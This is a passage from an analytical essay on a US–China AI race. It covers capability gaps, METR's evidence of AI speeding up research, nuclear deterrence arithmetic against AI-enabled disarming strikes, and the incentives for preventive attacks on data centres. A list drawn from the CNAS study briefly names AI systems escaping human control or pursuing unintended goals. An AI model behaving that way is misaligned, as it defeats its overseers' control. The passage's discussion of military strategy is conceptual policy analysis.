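Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same level an average of 7 months later, ranging from 4 to 14 months. Chan similarly puts the gap at several months or more.

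By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Stanford compares Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. Users may barely notice a difference that matters a great deal in cyberattacks or engineering, so Epoch's index is probably the better guide to military potential. Epoch's index also expresses the gap in months, which a government would need to know.

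A more recent comparison suggests that the gap is not growing, at least when measured in months. Epoch finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. But all these figures cover only released models. If American companies have much stronger systems that they haven't released, the real lead is longer.

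### Is AI research speeding up?

The strongest evidence that a lead might grow comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading American developer, interviewing staff and studying internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

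METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

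AI has to make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If each used to provide half of it and only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1.5 + 0.5 = 2). Researchers also need computers for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the output with the same computers takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra puts the required speed-up at four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

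Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A government that believed this would feel it had very little time, even if the belief turned out to be wrong.

Google's experience seems to have been different. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. In November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both could be true if AI now does a lot of the work but other delays still limit the overall pace. Google's finding is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's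 acceleration applies to the whole American industry, let alone to weapons laboratories.

### What could a six-month lead buy?

A lead in AI has a size (how much better the leader's AI is) and a length (how long the rival needs to reach the same level). Faster research can increase one without increasing the other.

Suppose the United States finishes a model that doubles the speed of its AI research, and China is six months behind. By the time China has an equivalent model, the United States has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead in progress has doubled. But China's research now runs at double speed too, so it needs only six months to reach the current American level, and the lead in time is still six months. If China's research never accelerated, it would be five and a half years behind after five years.

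Now suppose that the American model can design a new long-range drone. Without further help from AI, design takes 12 months, testing 24, setting up factories 12, and training and doctrine 12, for a total of five years. With AI's help, design takes 1 month, testing 12, setting up factories 6, and training and doctrine 5, for a total of two years. Cotra's formula gives a similar result. If physical experiments mattered as much as labour, ten times as much labour would make the work about three times as fast. Once the first drones are in service, the United States adds 50 a month.

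| Scenario | First US drones | First Chinese drones | US monopoly | Drones added during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up the work | Month 60 | Month 66 | 6 months | 300 |
| AI speeds it up in both countries | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | 300 |
| AI speeds it up only in the United States | Month 24 | Month 66 | 42 months | 2,100 |
| As above, but China steals the AI after a year and starts again with it | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months | 600 |

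These numbers are invented, and in practice the stages would overlap. But they show that a short lead doesn't disappear just because weapons take years to build. If both countries need the same time, the one that starts six months earlier also finishes six months earlier. Still, six months is not long to build up a useful force, decide to go to war and win. If defeating China with the drones took a year, China would have its own before the war ended.

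A lead becomes much more dangerous when the leader's AI speeds up its industry and the rival has nothing similar. In the third scenario, the United States has a lead of three and a half years and seven times as many drones. How long the rival goes without similar AI therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the leader's first model.

### Could a rival steal or copy its way back?

The quickest way for China to catch up would be to steal an American model's weights, which would spare it the cost of training the model. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from former employees of American companies. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

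Stealing a model would not make China equal to the United States. Running a million AI programmers takes a very large number of chips, so if China had a tenth of the available compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. It would also have to steal again each time the Americans made a major improvement. If research were moving twice as fast as before, a stolen model would go out of date in half the time.

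Theft might also become harder. Today many employees know a company's secrets, and a spy can bribe or threaten them. If AI systems did most of the research inside a closely guarded data centre, far fewer people would know anything worth stealing, and the leader could use its best models to defend its networks. Rivals could no longer distil the leader's models if it stopped selling access to them. But a company that keeps its best model secret gives up revenue from it, and the secrecy could alarm Beijing.

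### How likely is a decisive advantage?

Estimates of how likely a lead in AI is to become a decisive military advantage vary enormously, partly because they cover different situations. Delaney's figure of more than 50% is for a country that develops superintelligence alone, and a country with a six-month lead might be alone for only six months. Mitre takes wonder weapons seriously but says only that AGI might produce one.

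The main disagreement is about how far advanced AI could shorten the delay between a new idea and its military use. Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would soon remove most of the delay by running robot factories as well as laboratories. Sceptics expect testing, production and changes in military habits to take years however capable AI becomes. METR's findings give Aschenbrenner's view some support, since they show that AI can speed up research in at least one industry. But AI research is about the easiest kind to accelerate, because it is done mostly on computers, with quick and cheap experiments.

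A lead of about six months therefore looks too short for a country to gain military dominance through new hardware or economic growth. It could be long enough to gain a serious advantage in cyberattack and planning, which the country might use to win a limited war. A more lasting advantage would become much more likely if one country's AI sped up its factories for several years while the other's did not, but there is no sign of that yet.

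Nuclear weapons also limit all four routes, which is the main reason for Fearon's doubts in the collection from Perry World House and RAND.

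## Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

A country with much better AI than its rival still couldn't safely dictate terms if the rival could destroy its cities in return. To do so, it would first have to be able to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, stop the order to fire from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could help with all three but probably wouldn't make any of them reliable enough to use.

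### How nuclear forces survive

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) explains that states protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers, so an attacker would have to solve several unrelated problems at once. Russia and China also carry missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies entirely on submarines.

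Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to find, because silos never move. They used to be safe because few enemy missiles could land close enough to break the silos open. According to the Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Accuracy matters so much because the destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses therefore helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful.

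This improvement came mostly from better guidance, not AI. Silos still have some value because their owner can fire the missiles before the attacker's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. But this leaves little time to decide. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and one fired from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten.

Mobile launchers survive by hiding in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and by moving at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's launchers. AI is well suited to this search because intelligence agencies collect far more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. The agencies also have photographs of many launchers for training the AI, partly because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

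How often an attacker can locate a missile truck matters as much as whether it can recognise one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a scenario in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones help fill the gaps. A truck moving at 60 km/h can travel 24 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,800 square kilometres. If the gap fell to 6 minutes, the circle would shrink to about 110 square kilometres, which an attacker could cover with far fewer warheads. But the defender has easy ways to respond. Driving twice as fast makes the circle four times as large, and every convincing decoy gives the attacker another truck to follow.

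Missile submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones might then follow the submarine. But Winter-Levy points out that these drones can't operate for long, that covering an ocean would take an enormous number, and that the defender could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be disastrous.

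Submarines haven't always been safe, though. Press (2023) writes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. The Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Press warns that a technical breakthrough could turn a country's safest weapons into its most vulnerable ones without the country noticing.

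Bombers are vulnerable on the runway but can scatter to other airfields or stay in the air. An attacker would have to catch them all on the ground, and an attack on the other forces might give their crews enough warning to take off.

### Stopping the order to fire

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications a state uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect missile launches, ground radars and flying command posts. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, which might survive even a direct nuclear hit. AI can do little to overcome that physical protection, but it might find a way to break into the computers used for command and control.

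Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten the command system, and the hardest to assess from outside. An attacker might blind the early-warning sensors or block messages to the launchers. But these networks are among the best protected in the world, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

Even if a physical attack followed before engineers could restore the system, retaliation might not need an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

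### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence systems have to detect warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them. Cheap decoys fly alongside the warheads. AI could help to tell the two apart, but only if it had good data about the decoys, and rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify that data.

Another approach is to attack a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases any decoys. This requires interceptors in orbit, most of which will be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that generally rates AI's potential highly, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Stopping a second missile launched from the same place would require many more.

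Missile defence is nonetheless improving. Press says new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as their predecessors, which lets a few ships protect a much larger area. Press thinks defences could now "mop up" the few weapons that survive a first strike, but doesn't expect an impenetrable shield.

A state that no longer trusted its missiles could use other means of delivery. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean by itself. A state could also smuggle a bomb into an enemy city in advance, perhaps in a shipment of drugs. Smuggling a bomb would be extremely dangerous for everyone, but an attacker trying to disarm the state would have to rule it out before feeling safe.

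### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
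|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops 80% of them, each original launcher has a 1% chance of landing a warhead (5% × 20%). The attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation rises from 0.6% to 37%, the same as if it destroyed each launcher with 99% reliability, but it still has a 63% chance of losing at least one city.

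These calculations assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but a cyberattack could affect all of them together. Suppose malware has a 50% chance of paralysing the whole force for long enough to let the attacker destroy it, and that if the malware fails, the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to about 50%. A defender whose launchers all use the same software or radio link may therefore be much less safe than the average suggests.

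A single failure can also affect the whole attack. If there is a 2% chance that the defender has discovered how to make its launchers invisible to the attacker's AI, the chance of a perfect strike can't exceed 98%, however well the missiles work. The attacker may not know this risk exists. Correlation makes a lucky success much more likely, but it also makes near-certainty harder to reach.

The attacker would also have to eliminate the other forces. If it had a 90% chance of eliminating each of the four (silos, trucks, submarines and bombers), and those chances were independent, it would have a 66% chance of eliminating them all. An attack that paralysed the command system could affect all four at once, so cyberattack seems the most worrying technical threat.

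### Why sceptics think deterrence will hold

James Fearon makes the broadest sceptical argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a 2025 chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He argues that a disarming strike would involve thousands of steps by people and machines that had never carried one out. Automating the human steps would add more hardware and software that could fail. Nobody could rehearse the strike on the real target, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success.

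The defender can make itself harder to disarm without AGI of its own. It can disconnect its command computers from outside networks, use printed tables of random codes, and build more decoys. If AI let the enemy track submarines in the oceans, the defender could move its missile submarines to lakes where enemy navies can't follow. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim, a co-author on an earlier article about deterrence, who suggested Lake Superior for the United States, Lake Baikal for Russia and Lake Qinghai for China. A general could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and the enemy couldn't predict the result however intelligent its AI was.

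Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can be counted on to lift the fog of war. One of the two reasons, according to Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), is that sensors can be faulty and enemies can plant false information. An attacker needs a theory of the enemy's deception to decide which data to ignore, and more data of equally doubtful quality may not show whether that theory is right.

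The other reason is computational complexity, meaning how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For example, if each of 20 objects on a radar screen could be a launcher or a decoy, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. With 40 objects there are about a trillion. A good program wouldn't check them one by one, but Geist argues that in the hardest cases no program could combine all the data in time to be useful.

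Lin admires the book but notes that this result applies to the worst case. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computation than a perfect one. This seriously limits Geist's argument, but while an approximate picture is very useful in an ordinary battle, relying on one could be disastrous in an attack that has to find every launcher.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, by designing better deceptions. Lin adds that the defender knows its own weapons and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be.

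Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a leader would have to trust the AI. Suppose an adviser tells the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a capability that nobody had ever tried. Winter-Levy also notes that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like, but not of what would happen if a rival won the AI race.

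A forthcoming analysis by Coates, described in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that even a country that alone possessed powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which would require succeeding at several very difficult technical tasks together.

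### Why others think it might not

The longest-standing challenge to this view comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who study counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Their 2017 paper, *The New Era of Counterforce*, argues that even without superintelligence, technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. More accurate missiles threaten silos, better sensors threaten mobile forces, and smaller arsenals since the Cold War leave fewer targets to hit.

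Press thinks sceptics often err by testing each new sensor alone and finding that it can't track submarines or trucks. In practice, the United States combines many sensors with years of watching where an enemy's forces go, when they communicate and which routes they prefer. But a history of finding Soviet submarines doesn't show that anyone can find American ones. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas made this objection in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), saying that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force was becoming vulnerable.

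Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it would cost too much, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can overwhelm a missile defence cheaply. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the attacker's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender can outbuild the attacker. The same savings could pay for huge fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones.

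Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research accounts for 28–48% of spending, administration and sales for 21–22%, and making and launching the products for the remaining 31–51%. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70–80%. That is possible, since production includes office work and expensive components, but AI would have to do much more than replace the designers. A smaller reduction could still matter if the rival's costs didn't fall at all.

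Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, claiming that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes what might follow, including demands for tribute and the annexation of large parts of the world. The commentary treats his claim as possible but uncertain.

### Where the two sides really disagree

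Some of the dispute is about facts that could in principle be checked, such as how far away a sensor can detect a modern submarine, how the cost of building a decoy that fools a good AI system compares with the cost of seeing through it, and whether command networks have flaws that would let one attack disable several forces. But much of the evidence is secret. Press says that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the current balance precisely, and that even Russia and China probably aren't certain how well their forces would survive.

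Other disagreements are about how to reason when the facts are missing. Fearon starts from what AI can't do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a private coin toss. He argues that if people can imagine any power they like for AGI, there are infinitely many threats and no sensible way to plan for them. Writers who take superintelligence more seriously reply, in effect, that people are bad at listing the methods available to something much cleverer than they are. Both points seem right. The sceptics have strong objections to every method anyone has described, but they can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

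The two sides also make different assumptions about how much time the defender has to respond. A defender can usually stay ahead if it reacts to each improvement, but it eventually becomes vulnerable if it doesn't. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create a dangerous period before the defender catches up, especially if the leader were only analysing existing intelligence better, because its rival might not notice. A programme to fill space with interceptors would be hard to miss, so the leader would probably find it easier to surprise a rival with better tracking than with better missile defence.

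Experts also disagree about what would count as success. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. AI might well make such partial success easier to achieve long before it made a perfect strike possible. But a government would have to be desperate to start a war in which it expected to lose two cities.

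### Large and small arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025 show how unequal the nuclear powers' arsenals are. The table leaves out India, Pakistan and Israel, as well as warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Country | Warheads | Main ways of protecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 4,300 | Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers |
| United States | About 3,700 | Silos, submarines and bombers |
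| China | About 600 | Silos, trucks, submarines and some bombers |
| France | About 290 | Submarines and aircraft |
| United Kingdom | About 225 | Submarines |
| North Korea | About 50 | Mostly trucks and tunnels |

The number of warheads matters less than the number of separate targets an attacker has to find. Britain has four missile submarines and always keeps at least one at sea. If the other three are in port, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding and sinking the one at sea has nearly a 95% chance of disarming Britain. The same success rate against each of 100 launchers gave a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. France also keeps at least one submarine at sea, but an attacker would have to destroy its nuclear-armed aircraft too. Both arsenals are quite safe while finding one submarine remains very difficult, but they would be much more exposed than the American or Russian arsenals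 if it became easy.

North Korea's launchers are easier to find than submarines, and it has too few missiles to be sure of overwhelming a defence. If it had 50 warheads on 50 separate launchers, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would have about an 8% chance of destroying them all. A missile defence that stopped 80% of the surviving warheads would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation to about 60%. That leaves about a 40% risk of losing a city, which is still a powerful deterrent. Fearon points out that North Korea's weapons already protect it from countries with vastly larger economies, and that the United States hasn't been able to force it to give up those weapons, despite having thousands more warheads.

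*US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) puts China's fast-growing arsenal at about 350 deliverable warheads and cites a US Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. China also has its own advanced AI industry, so it could use similar tools to protect its forces. For this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, but it is less confident about Russia, which has many more warheads and very little advanced AI. The essay treats nuclear weapons as a way to gain time, which helps only a country that can use the time to catch up. That seems too pessimistic about Russia, since old technology can be enough to keep a missile hidden.

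### Why a partial advantage is still dangerous

Geist thinks AI could have a huge effect on nuclear stability even if it never makes any country's forces vulnerable. A government that fears its weapons are vulnerable will try to protect them, and some ways of doing so are dangerous.

The obvious response is to build more launchers. Suppose a country wants an average of ten to survive an attack. If the enemy has an 80% chance of destroying each one, the country needs 50. If AI raises that chance to 95%, the country needs 200, and at 99% it needs 1,000. The enemy would see this as a build-up and might well respond with more missiles and sensors. Countries would also find it harder to reduce their arsenals, because each launcher they gave up would leave the enemy with one fewer to find.

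A country that can't afford more weapons may instead plan to launch the ones it has as soon as it detects an attack, before the incoming missiles land. This policy, called launch on warning, makes a disarming strike much harder, but it could turn a false alarm into a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously.

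A government might also worry that an attack would kill its leaders or cut off their orders. It could let more junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, but that would give more people the chance to make a terrible mistake. It could also automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI.

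Horowitz (2026) finds that when nuclear-armed states are confident in their second-strike capability, they seem less likely to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Horowitz stresses that the evidence is still early, but it suggests that a country trying to gain an advantage over its rival's nuclear forces could make itself less safe, even if its own weapons remained secure. Press similarly argues that a varied nuclear force makes a government less likely to assume the worst when it sees an ambiguous warning.

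## Who would have reason to strike first, the leader or the state behind?

A country that falls behind in AI may want to attack before its rival becomes too strong to resist, while the leader may want to attack before its rival catches up. These motives depend on opposite beliefs about how long the lead will last, so they are usually strongest at different times.

### When would the state behind attack?

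In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine what would make a government choose force. They leave aside the technical debate about AGI and consider how governments would react if progress towards it continued. They think the decision depends on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper.

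A government is more likely to attack if it thinks AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage. It is also more likely to attack if it expects the shift in power to be fast and permanent. China, for example, might accept five years of inferiority but not permanent inferiority. The odds of an attack are highest when a government holds all these beliefs.

The government also has to think that force would work. An attack would be much more likely to succeed if AGI required facilities so large that the rival had only a few.

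The consequences of an attack also depend heavily on the method. A missile strike on Texas could start a nuclear war, while a computer worm that ruined a training run might lead only to a diplomatic protest and a cyberattack in return.

Finally, it matters whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count as conflict both war and extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. Britain wouldn't bomb California to stop an American superintelligence, because it doesn't expect the United States to invade or blackmail it. A government that does expect a war will compare attacking now mainly with fighting later on worse terms, rather than with staying at peace.

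By these standards, China has little reason to attack today. Its models are only months behind, so the American lead doesn't look permanent. American companies have many data centres, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The speed of the shift is most likely to change quickly, especially if the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic continues and spreads to other American companies.

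Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders come to believe in very powerful AI. Advisers who persuade a president to take superintelligence seriously may therefore also persuade the president that it is worth fighting over.

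### Does racing invite an attack?

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these assumptions, if true, are reasons not to race. It doesn't defend the assumptions themselves.

China would then understand that an American superintelligence could overcome its nuclear deterrent, and would see the American project as a threat to its survival. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because a decisive advantage would by definition leave China unable to deter the United States. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, though strategists would normally call it preventive.

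An all-out nuclear attack would make no sense for China, since American retaliation would be at least as bad as American superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using malware, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. The attacker would need to destroy only enough to remove the American lead, and it could hope that Washington would also want to keep the war small. Relying on this seems risky, because on the same assumptions the United States would think its own survival depended on those data centres.

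There are three ways in which a country could race without much danger of provoking an attack:

- Its rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes, though it may be partly true of China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from an AI policy think tank, expects Beijing to watch American AI closely, but notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.
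- It might keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think a project this large would be almost impossible to hide, and IAPS doubts that American security is good enough to stop China from following the technical work.
- Its rival might expect to win. This requires a close race, in which the United States couldn't be confident of winning either.

The argument is convincing against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but weaker against someone who thinks there is, say, a 20% chance of that. A belief strong enough to justify spending money on a race might be much too weak to justify attacking a nuclear power, which could kill millions of people. China could respond to the same 20% chance by building more data centres.

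### Why might the leader attack?

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") treats the periods both before and after AGI arrives as potentially dangerous. Most discussion of AI and war stops when somebody gets AGI, but this paper also examines how the winner would respond to challengers.

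Once the leader had AGI, its government would no longer have to rely on others' claims about what the technology could do. It might have better cyber weapons or intelligence, which would make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. It would also know from its own experience which parts of a rival's programme mattered most. These advantages may help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly the more likely kind.

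But the leader has a preventive reason to attack only if it expects to lose its lead. A country that expects to be just as far ahead in twenty years can wait, and its rival may give way in the meantime without a fight.

The earlier worked example, a dispute over a stake worth 1 a year with a discount factor of 0.9, can show how this affects both countries. Suppose the United States can claim 80% of the stake while it alone has AGI, and 50% once China has it too. An American attack would make the monopoly permanent, and a Chinese attack would end it at once. Whichever country attacks loses 1, and another 100 if the attack leads to nuclear war.

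If the monopoly would otherwise last one year, peace is worth 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3 to the United States. A permanent monopoly is worth 8, or 7 after the ordinary cost of the attack. The United States therefore does better by attacking if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.7%. The same calculation for other cases gives these limits:

| How long the US monopoly would last without an attack | Highest risk of nuclear war the US would accept | Highest risk China would accept |
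|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7% | Wouldn't attack |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Forever | Wouldn't attack | 2.0% |

The leader has more reason to strike first when its lead is short, and the state behind has more reason when that lead is long. Making the American lead more secure would therefore reassure the United States but give China more reason to strike.

The numbers are invented, and assuming that an attack would settle the race favors the attacker. If an American attack only extended the monopoly from one year to two, the United States would gain 0.27, less than its ordinary losses from attacking, so it would have no reason to attack even if there were no risk of nuclear war. Fear of subjugation, however, would raise all of China's limits.

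The table also assumes that both governments make the same forecast. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so countries are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. If Washington thought that China would catch up within a year, while Beijing thought that it never would, both would have a reason to attack immediately.

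A state with a secure lead in AI could still be tempted to start a war. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which RAND summarises, Burdette and three colleagues note that a military or economic advantage could convince leaders they had new opportunities for aggression. AI could also make leaders expect to lose less in a war, for example by sending machines to fight in place of soldiers. The leading state might then attack over Taiwan or another dispute unrelated to keeping its monopoly.

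The leader might also attack an easier target than its main rival. If a country without nuclear weapons were close to building AGI, perhaps with a stolen model, the leader could bomb that country's data centres at much less risk to itself.

### What did the CNAS study recommend?

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 study for CNAS divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it. The state behind would probably feel the most pressure to attack when its rival was on the cusp, and the leader once it had a monopoly to lose. But Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government that didn't know which phase it was in could easily attack too early or decide that it was already too late.

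Stokes also describes five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend or escape human control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

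New military capabilities are the most obvious reason for a rival to attack quickly. Economic growth and influence over information would probably shift power more slowly, leaving more room for concessions. A government could also worry that a rival with no hostile plans would lose control of its AI, and being ahead in the race would not protect it from such an accident.

The study discusses military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. Stokes imagines a surprise Chinese breakthrough that leaves the United States behind, and wants Washington to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force could stop China from getting AGI first. Any plan for strikes would have to account for the risk of a general war. Wilkins quotes a passage on sabotage by a "laggard state", in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale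 retaliation.

But none of the study's nine recommendations is to attack China. One is to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI programme, which could well show that bombing would be useless or too dangerous. At an online event the following week, Stokes called for concrete planning, saying that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures.

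Some accounts of the study left out this distinction. Wilkins's headline was close to the original in saying it was time to consider strikes, but the article opened by describing the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, treated the strikes themselves as the recommendation.

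RAND has already run similar exercises. In *Infinite Potential*, participants learn that China is starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, and must advise the American president on how to respond. RAND ran this scenario six times.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington watchdog group, called the idea of striking data centres because of how China might use them in future "the height of recklessness" and warned that such a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. This is a strong objection to carrying out a strike but a weaker one to studying it, since a government that has never thought about the consequences might make a worse decision in a panic.

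China can use the same reasoning, which is a bigger problem. If being close to AGI makes a Chinese data centre a legitimate target, it also makes an American one a target, and American companies are more likely to reach AGI first. Chinese planners may also read Stokes's study as a sign that they need to hide their own programme or prepare retaliatory strikes.

### Would a democratic leader be less dangerous?

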